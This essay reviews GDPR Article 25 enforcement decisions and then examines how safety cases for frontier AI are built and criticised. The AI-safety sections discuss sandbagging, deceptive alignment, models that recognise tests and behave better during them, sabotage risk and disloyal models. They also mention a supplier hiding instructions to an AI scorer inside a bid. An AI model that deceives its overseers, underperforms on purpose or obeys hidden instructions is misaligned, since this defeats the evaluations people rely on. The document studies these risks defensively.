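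This comparison is biased because many cases began with a leak or a complaint, and a leak exposes poor access control more readily than excessive data collection. The list shows what authorities notice, which may differ from what harms people most.

Dewitte also criticises the decisions themselves. Authorities often add Article 25 to a list of violations without giving a reason specific to it. They seldom explain how they weighed the four factors, and they rarely say what the organisation should have done, so engineers looking for guidance usually have to infer the right design from a description of the faulty one.

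An Irish decision from 2022 is more helpful than most because it named alternative safeguards. The Data Protection Commission (2022), which supervises Meta in the EU, examined tools on Facebook and Instagram that helped people find friends by phone number or email address. Outsiders had entered random numbers and matched the hits to profiles, and a data set covering 533 million Facebook users appeared online. Meta had limited how many searches an account could make and had a team working against scraping, but the regulator found these measures inadequate. One alternative it named was to return several near matches instead of the exact profile, so that a scraper could not tell whose number it was.

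An engineer could build that, and someone could easily write it up as a pattern. But Dewitte points out that even here, the regulator called its proposed measures viable without explaining how it reached that view.

### Ten documents that proved too little

Another Irish case depended on whether a company could *show* that it had protected people. Facebook reported twelve data breaches in the six months to December 2018, and the inquiry examined the software bugs behind them. One bug let people see posts by users who had blocked them, or send those users messages. Another gave outside apps access to photos that users hadn't agreed to share.

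The Data Protection Commission (2022) set out in broad terms what it expected from a company of this size: regular risk assessments, a system for preventing and finding bugs that included code review and several layers of testing, and a procedure for responding to incidents. To demonstrate all this, the company would need audits, checks that staff followed the policies, and proper records. Facebook objected that the regulator was being too prescriptive, but the regulator disagreed.

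The regulator considered ten documents especially relevant to risk assessment. Eight were undated. Five were pages from Facebook's internal wiki that summarised its security teams and policies for employees. One was a chart of when risk assessments were planned, and two showed who would work on them. The other two were an extract from an unfinished draft and an audited report on Workplace, a separate product for businesses.

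The regulator said it did not criticise the format or content of the wiki pages, and that it would be wrong to impose a rigid approach to internal procedures. But an outsider could not use a high-level summary to check whether the measures worked. The timetable showed that Facebook had scheduled some assessments, but the regulator received no evidence of how they were carried out or what they found.

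Facebook replied that the pages did demonstrate compliance as part of a larger structure, and that nobody could assess every possible interaction between pieces of software. The second point is true, but the regulator had never asked for such an assessment. It wanted to see actual risk assessments for the products involved, including their scope, methods and conclusions.

The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning 12 Facebook personal data breaches* records a fine of 17 million euros for violations of Articles 5(2) and 24(1), the GDPR's rules on accountability. The inquiry examined the articles on security but not Article 25, and the only violations it announced concerned accountability. Facebook may have had decent security measures, but it was fined because it could not demonstrate them. Dewitte counts the decision as relevant to data protection by design because he reads the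 articles together. The lesson applies there too, since a company could write "we use the eight privacy design strategies" on its wiki and still be unable to prove it.

### No measure is compulsory

In three decisions, the Finnish authority stated that data protection by design "does not require the adoption of any specific measures". A controller must instead choose measures that are appropriate for implementing the data protection principles in the particular case.

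This gives controllers a lot of freedom, but within limits. The same authority investigated Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, after a hacker obtained patient records and blackmailed the company. About 15,000 patients later received threats too, and some of their records circulated online. The server had no firewall, and its administrator account was poorly secured. The authority fined Vastaamo 608,000 euros for breaching several articles, including Article 25. No rule requires every controller to have a firewall, but it is hard to imagine an appropriate way to keep therapy notes on a server without one.

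The case of Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden shows why the analysis has to come before the measure. The hospital had an access control system, so it could have claimed to use Hoepman's "restrict" tactic. But it had not worked out precisely which staff needed which data, or considered patients who were especially vulnerable or well known. The Swedish authority found that staff permissions were far too broad as a result.

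A catalogue can't be a safe harbour under Article 25, because a controller can use a listed measure and still violate the article, or comply without using it.

### Where the authorities disagree

Article 25 is supposed to prevent harm, but authorities differ on whether they can enforce it before harm has happened. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found that some are willing to do so. The Italian authority warned the phone company Iliad about a sign-up form that forced customers to accept the use of their data for marketing, although Iliad neither used their data that way nor planned to. The Belgian authority has held that Article 25 can apply before any processing takes place, and the Irish authority reads the article as covering potential risks.

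Other regulators want evidence of an actual incident before they act. In Austria, a man complained that poor safeguards in a public repository exposed his personal data, and the authority declined to act because he couldn't show that anyone had improperly seen it. Even a single authority can be inconsistent. The Belgian authority decided five cases about the unlawful use of personal data in elections and found a violation of Article 25 in only one.

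The early approach fits the purpose of the law much better. If a design becomes unlawful only after it has hurt someone, the controller has little legal reason to examine it in advance. However, the Austrian position lets an authority with limited staff concentrate on real cases.

Authorities are also reluctant to say which measures would be adequate. In 2021 the Italian authority ordered TikTok to keep out children under 13. It had decided that asking users their age and monitoring their behaviour was not enough, but it gave no specific guidance on what would be. This reluctance is understandable, because an authority that approves a method may find it hard to object when the method fails.

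In one exception, the Greek authority judged between two named techniques and gave a reason that other companies can use. The telecommunications company Cosmote had pseudonymised customers' call and location data, replacing the identifying details with codes, and kept it for a year to produce statistics. The authority said Cosmote should have anonymised the data instead, because the company held the keys and could reverse the process.

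Two decisions about software for supervising online exams are even more instructive, because regulators accepted one university's use of it but not the other's. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the IT University of Copenhagen and Bocconi University in Milan both used programs that recorded students taking exams at home.

| | Copenhagen | Bocconi |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | Video, sound and screen during the exam only, with irrelevant details such as search history left out | Video, plus data that could reveal students' private lives, such as which applications were in use |
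| Retention | 21 days | Five years, plus 12 months after any legal dispute |
| Result | Complied with Article 25 | Fine of 200,000 euros |

The Danish authority also noted that Copenhagen had looked for the least intrusive product on the market, encrypted the recordings and limited who could watch them. These choices match Hoepman's "select", "destroy", "obfuscate" and "restrict" tactics quite closely, though the decision does not seem to use his terms. The two rulings came from different authorities, which may have applied slightly different standards. Still, a designer would learn more from this pair of cases than from most fines, and published approvals like Copenhagen's are rare.

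### Reading the fines

According to the annex of the review by Michelakaki and Barros Vale, decisions that mentioned Article 25 had led to about 772 million euros in fines by early 2023. That total is misleading because two of the four Irish decisions, both against Meta, account for 670 million of it. In a case with a much smaller fine, a Romanian association of apartment owners paid 500 euros for displaying a man's picture, taken from its security camera, on a notice.

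Adding up the headline fines greatly overstates what authorities have charged for poor design, because some fines also covered other breaches. The Instagram decision on children's accounts brought a fine of 405 million euros, but only 75 million of it was for breaches of Article 25. The 265 million euro fine in the scraping case was entirely for Article 25, so about half of the combined total for the two decisions was for breaches of that article. Cosmote's fine was 6 million euros, of which 1.3 million was for Article 25.

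The more recent "token" decision against Meta is an exception. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced fines of 251 million euros that December, including 240 million for breaches of Article 25. The case also illustrates how a design fails.

In September 2018, attackers got into about 29 million Facebook accounts, roughly 3 million of them in Europe, by using three features together. "View As" let people see their own page as someone else would, and a tool for birthday greetings could appear on that page. Someone who used both with a new video uploader, introduced in 2017, received a token, which is a coded identifier that Facebook uses to recognize a user and decide what they may see. This token gave full access to the account of the person they had chosen in "View As". They could then repeat the process from that account, and the attackers automated this.

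The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* explains that the tokens violated the rule on defaults by giving unnecessarily broad access to personal data. Hoepman's "restrict" tactic is the right idea here, since a token that allowed only video uploads would have done far less damage. But the fault appeared only when three features interacted, and an engineer could have applied the tactic to each feature separately without noticing the fault. A threat analysis of how the features exchanged data would have been more likely to find it.

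The decision came more than six years after the attack, which is not unusual for a large inquiry. In November 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a fine of 11 million euros over Tinder users' requests for their data, in an inquiry it had opened in January 2020. Engineers who wait for a ruling before deciding how to design a system will have replaced that system by the time the ruling is issued.

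Courts have also begun to derive specific requirements from the general wording. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Russmedia, whose Romanian marketplace had carried an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The Court held, relying on Article 25 and related articles, that such a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. This supports Dewitte's view that a broad rule can produce concrete duties, though the site still has to work out how to do the checks.

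In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a set of changes to the GDPR known as the Digital Omnibus. The changes would narrow the definition of personal data, which would reduce what Article 25 covers without rewriting the article itself.

### Did people end up better protected?

Enforcement records can't be used to work out how often privacy designs fail, because they contain failures without a count of successes. If an authority fines ten hospitals for poor access control, the country may have ten such hospitals or a thousand. A rise in fines could mean that designs are getting worse or that authorities are working harder.

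Audits are more informative because they include organisations that haven't obviously done anything wrong. Michelakaki and Barros Vale cite the UK authority's audits of 11 trusts that run groups of schools. About 72% had not documented or explained how they minimised and pseudonymised data, and 54% had not built privacy into how they managed projects and risks. The sample is small, and because these trusts had agreed to take part, trusts in general may well do worse.

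In 2013, before the GDPR, Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good examined ten privacy incidents at Google and Facebook in a paper called *Privacy by Design*. They asked what would have happened if the companies had followed good principles of privacy engineering and usability, and concluded that the companies might have avoided all ten incidents. One was the launch of Google Buzz, a social network that turned the people a user emailed most into a list of contacts that others could see.

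This is encouraging for anyone who writes catalogues, but it is weak evidence. Rubinstein and Good knew how each incident turned out, and it is much easier to find the principle that would have prevented a known failure than to pick it from a long list beforehand. They also chose only incidents. The principles would look less important if Google and Facebook had ignored them in a hundred other products that caused no trouble. The study would also miss products that followed the principles and failed anyway.

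Rubinstein and Good blamed business interests, which often overshadowed privacy, more than a shortage of design guidelines. This agrees with the interviews in which developers said their employers wanted to keep the data. If Rubinstein and Good are right, a better catalogue would have done little for Google Buzz unless someone with the authority to delay the launch had read it.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that European firms responded to the GDPR by reducing the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, relative to similar American firms. They used seven years of records from a large cloud computing company. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that just after the law took effect, websites connected to 15% fewer outside companies, such as advertisers and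 analytics services, when serving European visitors. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018.

The fall in storage is the best sign so far that the law changed what companies hold, and less stored data means less to leak. But the GDPR introduced new consent rules, stronger rights, large fines and Article 25 together, and the study can't separate their effects. A firm might have deleted old files because its lawyers were worried, without redesigning anything. Storage volume is also a poor measure of sensitivity, since a few kilobytes of leaked therapy notes can do more harm than a terabyte of server logs.

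None of this work isolates the effect of a catalogue. The companies in the cloud study may never have heard of Hoepman's strategies, and those that had would have faced the same fines as the rest. Spain's AEPD published its guide with strategies and patterns in 2019, when authorities in some other countries had nothing similar. Researchers could try to test the guide's effect by comparing Spanish systems from before and after that date with similar systems elsewhere, and checking whether the Spanish ones began collecting less data or deleting it sooner.

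## How safety cases for advanced AI are built, and which parts can be reused

Facebook gave the Irish regulator documents about its security, but no outsider could work out from them whether the measures were effective. The author of a safety case has to spell out each step of the argument that the measures work, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step they reject. Writing a safety case from scratch takes a lot of work, and researchers have begun to publish outlines and fragments for other developers to reuse.

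### From a top claim to a test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most detailed outlines. It sets out how a developer could argue that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, such as from hacking. The paper came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It uses an *inability argument*, which is an argument that the model can't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards.

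A safety case starts with a top claim and a context. In Goemans and colleagues' example, the claim is that deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and the context includes who can use the model and how. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded, so the safety case for a downloadable model has to cover risks further into the future. Goemans and colleagues leave others to decide what counts as unacceptable, because that also depends on the model's benefits. They also avoid a numerical limit, which would suggest a precision that nobody has.

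Nobody can test a claim this broad, so the author breaks it into smaller ones. The template mostly uses two kinds of argument. *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, such as one claim for each type of attack. *Substitution* swaps a claim for a similar one that is easier to check, so "the model is bad at finding security flaws" becomes "the model fails this set of exercises". Decomposition needs a side-claim to justify it, that the parts cover the whole, and substitution needs one that the exercises resemble the real task. A *defeater* is a reason a step might still fail.

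The table follows one branch of the template from top to bottom, with a doubt that could defeat each step.

| Subject | Claim | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | The model poses no unacceptable risk | The developer may have missed a type of risk, or several acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one |
| Cyber risk | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | New kinds of attack may do harm before anyone notices them |
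| Known attacks | The model poses no unacceptable risk through known kinds of attack | Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know the easiest ones |
| One scenario | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | The exercises chosen to test this may not resemble real attacks |
| Exercises | The model can't do so on a set of exercises in finding security flaws | A developer in a hurry to release may choose exercises that the model does badly |
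| Test conditions | The model can't do so when it works automatically with some human oversight | It might do better in other conditions, such as helping a person through a chat window |
| Result | The model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline | The testers may not have got the best out of it |

The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark them, since the player either finds the string or doesn't. Setting the pass mark is harder, because the developer has to know how well a non-expert and an apprentice would do with only an internet search. Ideally the developer would measure this in an experiment, but volunteers may not try as hard as criminals.

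The doubt in the last row has two possible causes. The testers may have made too little effort. If so, they should try better prompts, give the model tools and train it further on similar tasks until the gains become small. Or the model may be *sandbagging*, doing badly on purpose. Training it on correct solutions should reveal a hidden ability, but this can fail if the solutions are poor. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but the developer of a current model would need to argue this again.

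Only the bottom row reports a measurement, and the rows above it are arguments. The template treats each claim as either true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that future cases assign probabilities. If a branch has eight steps and each independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a long argument can be unconvincing even when each step is convincing.

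### When the model is no longer unable

In 2024, the obvious starting point for a safety case was an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) gives an early sketch in which the developer lists dangerous abilities as red lines and provides evidence that the model crosses none of them. Goemans and colleagues noted that developers already relied on such arguments, whether or not they said so.

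Models have since become much better at hacking. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 to half on average. The template sets its threshold at the apprentice level. The institute's tasks may differ from those a developer would choose, and solving a task alone isn't the same as helping a beginner solve it. Still, it is hard to see how the developer of a leading model could now defend the bottom row of the table.

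The trend has also accelerated. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raises the estimated growth per year from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

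These rates affect how much warning a developer gets. Suppose a developer's current model can handle tasks a quarter as long as those the developer considers dangerous. Its successors would reach that length after two doublings, which take 16 months at the older rate and just over nine at the newer one. The safety case for the current model still holds when a better model appears, but it can weaken because outsiders keep finding ways to get more out of old models.

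Inability arguments remain useful for weaker models and for abilities that no model yet has. In other cases, a developer must argue either that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm (a *control* argument) or that the model could cause harm but consistently won't (a *trustworthiness* argument). Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen possible arguments in *Safety Cases* (2024) and gave none full marks on all three of their criteria: how soon developers could use it, how much confidence it could provide, and how well it would work for very powerful systems.

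Trustworthiness is harder to establish than inability, because a developer needs evidence about how the model will behave in untested situations. But much of the cyber template still applies. Anyone testing a safeguard still has to describe the attackers and show that the test resembles a real attack and that the testers tried hard enough. So the scenarios, side-claims and doubts can be reused, but each safety case needs its own results and conclusion.

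### Templates, patterns and overlapping types

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reusable material. A template is the outline of a whole case, with gaps for the details of a particular system. A pattern is a smaller piece of reasoning that deals with one recurring problem and can go into many cases. The step from a dangerous ability to a set of exercises would fit a case about biological weapons just as well, so it could become a pattern.

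In practice, templates and patterns overlap. The cyber template covers one type of risk and would form part of a larger case. Each of Lee and colleagues' patterns has its own top claim and looks rather like a small template.

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments. They found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than an existing one without establishing how safe the existing one was. Many gave no standard for the quality of their evidence, and at most a tenth of the studies connected the claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues used this material to build a classification of claims, arguments and evidence.

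| Part of the case | Type | What the developer asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based | The system is safe, or at least as safe as another one |
| Claim | Constrained | The system is safe within limits, such as text-only use by authorised staff |
| Claim | Capability-limited | The system is safe because it lacks certain tools, access or abilities, or refuses to use them |
| Argument | Demonstrative | Each layer of protection meets its standard, or one catches what another misses |
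| Argument | Comparative | The system does no worse than a chosen alternative |
| Argument | Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit, or the developer followed a recognised framework |
| Argument | Causal or explanatory | Engineers found the cause of a failure and removed it |
| Argument | Capability-oriented | Restrictions, or the model's own limits, prevent the harm |
| Argument | Normative | The system meets accepted standards |

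The evidence is of seven types: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, mathematical models of risk, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and studies of the model's internal workings.

Lee and colleagues stress that the types are "lenses on safety reasoning, rather than disjoint buckets", and they expect a real case to fit several at once. For example, a developer could claim that a system is as safe as its predecessor (assertion-based) provided that only trained staff use it (constrained). The classification itself lists an argument from following a recognised framework as both risk-based and normative. The types are meant to make an author ask several questions about one piece of reasoning, such as what limits it assumes and what kind of evidence could support it.

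This seems right, but the overlap calls for the same care as with Hoepman's strategies, because a certificate listed under two headings is still only one piece of evidence for the claim.

Some of the example arguments are weak. For an argument from a framework, Lee and colleagues suggest the premise that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". A developer who could prove that would need little else in the safety case. Classifying an argument helps a reviewer see which premise to challenge, but it doesn't make the premise true.

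### Four patterns and a tender evaluation

The four patterns deal with problems that Lee and colleagues consider typical of modern AI.

| Pattern | Problem | Top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Developers find new abilities and risks only by testing the finished model | The system is safe for these tasks, in this context, under these controls |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | There are no correct answers to score the system against | The system is at least as safe as a named alternative |
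| Continuous evolution | Models, data and tools keep changing | The system remains acceptably safe after this update |
| Threshold comparator | Several numerical limits apply and may conflict | The system meets the stated limits in this context |

Each entry describes the problem, suitable claims, arguments and evidence, and an example structure. In the entry for continuous evolution, the developer shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that ongoing safety measurements stay within preset limits. Unlike a good privacy pattern, an entry has no field for the pattern's drawbacks. This omission matters because reviewers most need to know how an argument can fail.

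Lee and colleagues test the framework in the paper only through their own case study of a government procurement process in which two people independently score each supplier's bid. A pilot system replaced one scorer with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Bids have no objectively correct score, so the team used the marginal-risk pattern and claimed that the new process was "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one.

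The two kinds of reviewer pair scored 200 synthetic bids. Pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8%. The marginal risk is the difference between the two:

MR = R(AI + human) − R(human + human) = 2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points

Lee and colleagues conclude that the organisation can safely adopt the system alongside its human reviewers or as a partial replacement for them. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A gap of 0.2 points on 200 bids is less than half a bid. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because two reviewers can agree on a bad score. The claim covers safety and fairness, but the only numerical results are for consistency. For instance, a supplier could hide instructions to the AI in its bid, and a consistency test on made-up bids would be unlikely to reveal this.

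The paper is also unclear about what its 5% pass mark applies to. In one place it is the difference between the two processes' rates, and in another it is the AI pair's own rate of 2.8%. The system passes either way. But if the mark applies to the difference, an AI pair that was inconsistent 8% of the time would also pass, even though that is well over twice the human rate.

The case study shows that people who know the framework can fill it in. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers find more of the mistakes in a case written with the framework than in one written without it. The faults in the tender case suggest that this test would be worth running, since the structure made them fairly easy to find but didn't stop the authors from making them.

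### The objection from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of what it involves. Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers in older industries begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. Aircraft are safe, Feakins and colleagues write, because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the risk, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

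They also want developers to follow the established order of work. A team first lists the hazards, or potential sources of harm, and considers how likely and severe the harm would be. It then removes the hazards it can and reduces the others, and a named person accepts whatever risk remains. In Britain, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop when further improvements would cost grossly more than they were worth.

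A developer can rarely remove from the training data all the information that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could train the model on human feedback to refuse requests for such help, then train it further on written safety rules to address requests that still get through. Someone has to accept the remaining risks, including that training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

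Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyber template too. It claims that the model creates no unacceptable risk of *new* kinds of attack, and supports this with evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, without an argument connecting the two. The missing argument would be hard to write, because monitoring might show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack, but not that the model can't enable one. Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm could come too fast for the developer to respond, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model.

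The complaint about timing is only partly fair, because Goemans and colleagues said that they were addressing release decisions and that earlier decisions also mattered. There is also a deeper disagreement about what evidence is available. Lee and colleagues argue that developers discover what a model can do after training it, so a safety case has to rest more on the model's behavior than on its design. If they are right, a reviewer can infer less from the careful development of a model than from the careful development of an aircraft.

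But if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, a good result may mean little. Evidence about how the model was trained is valuable because the model can't fake it by behaving well during a test. This evidence includes what the developer rewarded in training and what happened when researchers trained similar models in the same way. Feakins and colleagues are right that a safety case without this evidence is incomplete, even if the evidence will rarely be enough on its own.

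### A worked case on deceptive alignment

Feakins and colleagues sketch the kind of safety case they want, with the top claim that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context. The case covers two hazardous events, the model providing help with weapons and *deceptive alignment*, which roughly means that the model behaves as its developers want while secretly pursuing other goals. Researchers don't agree on a definition of deceptive alignment, so whoever writes the case has to choose between two published ones.

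The branch on deceptive alignment divides into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. One claim about development is that a training method made the model's written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reached its answers, which a measured increase in faithfulness would support. Other claims rest on studies of whether the model can detect when it is being tested, and on oversight by a second model. After release, monitoring should detect unfaithful reasoning in a sample of conversations, and the developer would compare the monitoring's accuracy with that of human checkers.

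The York sketch meets the standard its paper sets for others, because a reader can see which stage of the model's life each control belongs to. But it gives every figure as "X%" without specifying how large X must be. A training method that made reasoning 10% more faithful might leave plenty of room for deception. Like the cyber template, the sketch also relies on a substitute claim, in this case replacing "the model isn't deceptive" with "its reasoning is faithful on our tests", but it covers much less of how that step could fail. The two would work well together, because the York sketch has a better account of the model's history and the cyber template has a better list of reasons for doubt.

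### Starting from the whole system

Ibrahim Habli, one of the three critics, had already helped to write an alternative, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the system that people will use and treats the AI model as one component. BIG means that the argument should be balanced (weighing safety against other values such as fairness), integrated (combining the technical and social sides) and grounded in established safety practice.

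The argument has several modules. The top one is ethical and covers whether the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's freedom fall fairly on everyone affected. It would rule out a system that gave one group all the risk and none of the benefit. The next level covers the safety of the whole system, including the staff, the backup equipment and the monitoring. The lowest level covers individual models, with one module for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models.

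One example is a satellite that uses AI to spot wildfires. The hazards are that the emergency services miss a fire or go to one that doesn't exist. The engineers derive requirements from these hazards. The system must detect 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument picks up in the area, locate each to within 200 metres, and alert the services within three hours of the fire starting. It mustn't raise more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month. The engineers can trace each number back to possible harm to people, and the model's developers then know how good it has to be.

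Describing the context is much harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything its users will do with it. Habli and colleagues reply that a model can't cause harm by itself. Building a weapon also requires materials and the intention to use them, so a claim about a dangerous ability is partly a claim about society. This is a good reason to describe the context, though it becomes less convincing as models act more on their own.

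Because safety cases are modular, a practical compromise is possible. The developer would write the module on the general model, and a hospital or car maker would include it in a case for its own system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried something similar in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), using an invented robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work near people. They focused on the risk that the agent was secretly working against the company, partly because Google DeepMind had published research that could serve as the developer's module. They found that customers would benefit from modules like this, but that frontier model developers don't currently provide them.

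### What older industries learned about reuse

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and safety cases were extended to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the company has to show how it meets that goal, much as under Article 25.

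Engineers who write many safety cases naturally copy from old ones. In 1997 Tim Kelly and John McDermid of York proposed reusing arguments more carefully by writing up successful ones as patterns, in a format adapted from software design. An engineer could then see what an argument was for and when it applied, instead of copying pages from another project and hoping the argument still held. One of Kelly's patterns shows how to argue that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

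The graphical notation that Kelly developed for safety arguments became common. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used it. This shows that engineers found the notation usable, but it doesn't show that the notation made aircraft safer or that the patterns helped.

The best-known failure of a safety case also comes from military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who wrote it missed dangers it was meant to identify. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

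Reusable material could make this worse. A template shows what a finished case looks like, so someone who already believes the system is safe can fill in each box without looking for hazards. Barrett and colleagues also worry that AI can now write coherent-looking documents when nobody at the company understands the system. A safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers had thought hard about the risks, but that evidence is becoming less reliable.

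### Does the method work?

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that regulating through safety cases is effective. Organisations adopt the method because it seems sensible. Privacy catalogues are in much the same position, although researchers have had about sixty years to gather evidence on safety cases.

Habli and colleagues reply that the method's greatest strength is the mindset behind it, a habit of thinking about safety early, continually and in the open. On this view, the Nimrod team produced the document without adopting the mindset. That may well be true, but if every failure is blamed on the wrong mindset, no accident could count against the method.

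Goemans and colleagues make the more modest case that an explicit argument shows people where they disagree, even though some claims in their template may turn out to be false. Later work by Feakins and colleagues gives this some support, because they could pick out the exact claim about new kinds of attack that they thought lacked an argument. Barrett and colleagues report another benefit from their robotics trial, where checking whether they understood the case well enough led them to change the system and the decision as well as the document. However, the company in the trial was imaginary, and they didn't try the tests they had devised to measure a decision-maker's understanding.

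Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that writing safety cases would distort how researchers think. Someone whose task is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it. Greenblatt would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence and publish risk reports. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so the objection applies only to cases written at the end. But an engineer who starts early still knows which conclusion the company wants, and may be biased in the same way.

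One remedy, suggested by Clymer and colleagues, is for reviewers to read a safety case together with a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But a risk case could still be useful alongside a safety case even if it is a poor replacement for one, and having someone with no stake in the release write it seems a promising answer to Greenblatt.

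### What AI developers publish

Leading developers publish a *system card* with most major models, describing the tests they ran, the risks they found and what they did about them. Feakins and colleagues see this as an implicit safety argument. A system card usually contains plenty of evidence and some claims, but readers often have to work out why a given test result makes the release acceptable, and the card seldom lists ways the reasoning could fail.

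Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety policies, and some publications come closer to being safety cases themselves. Google DeepMind's research on secretly disloyal models is structured like one. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which used evidence to argue that the risk was very low but not negligible. Such a report estimates a risk instead of arguing that a system is safe, which is roughly what Greenblatt wants. It still needs an argument, because no test measures the chance of sabotage directly.

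California's 2025 act on frontier AI also requires large developers to publish their safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Those could be safety cases, but a summary of results would probably be enough. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of developers that sign it. They must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, justifying why the remaining risks are acceptable and describing the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a top claim with its argument and defeaters. However, the public may see only a summary, so a hospital that wants to build on the developer's reasoning may not be able to read it.

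## Design catalogues that already exist for AI systems

Safety-case patterns help people argue that an AI system is safe, but not build it. To build one, engineers can already use several catalogues of design patterns and risk measures. Some of the earliest came from Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. The Data61 group complained that AI ethics principles were too general for engineers to use, much as Hoepman had complained about privacy principles.

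### Interviews with 21 practitioners

In early 2021 the group interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at the agency. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021, *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*). Each interviewee received a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary ethics principles beforehand.

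Nineteen of the 21 interviewees discussed reliability and safety, but only three discussed human-centred values, which include respect for human rights and personal autonomy. Teams often wrote ethical requirements as general aims or left them out. One interviewee, describing a project to forecast the yield of a type of grass, said, "You do feel good about working on projects that provide environmental benefit", but nobody could test the software against that statement.

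Teams also tended to assess the risks once and then forget about them, although an AI system may keep changing as it learns from new data. When two principles conflicted, developers usually overrode one without letting the people affected decide. Many wanted to keep checking systems after release but had little guidance on how.

Lu and colleagues assumed from the start that the principles were too abstract, and none of their 13 findings tests this directly. Vague requirements would fit this assumption, but a busy team might write them for other reasons. All the interviewees worked for one research organisation, and engineers at a company that sells AI products might have different problems.

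### From privacy patterns to 63 AI patterns

The 2021 paper ends with a template for AI patterns and a first list of them. It cites the online library Privacy Patterns as an earlier use of patterns to put privacy by design into practice. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022), Lu, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 159 studies and also noted that reusable patterns already existed for privacy.

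The influence seems slight, because both mentions are brief and the pattern format comes from software engineering in general. The 2021 reference list includes the privacy library, but not the 2017 experiment by Perera and colleagues or the 2017 interviews by Hadar and colleagues. The group borrowed the idea of a catalogue without discussing whether engineers had used the earlier one.

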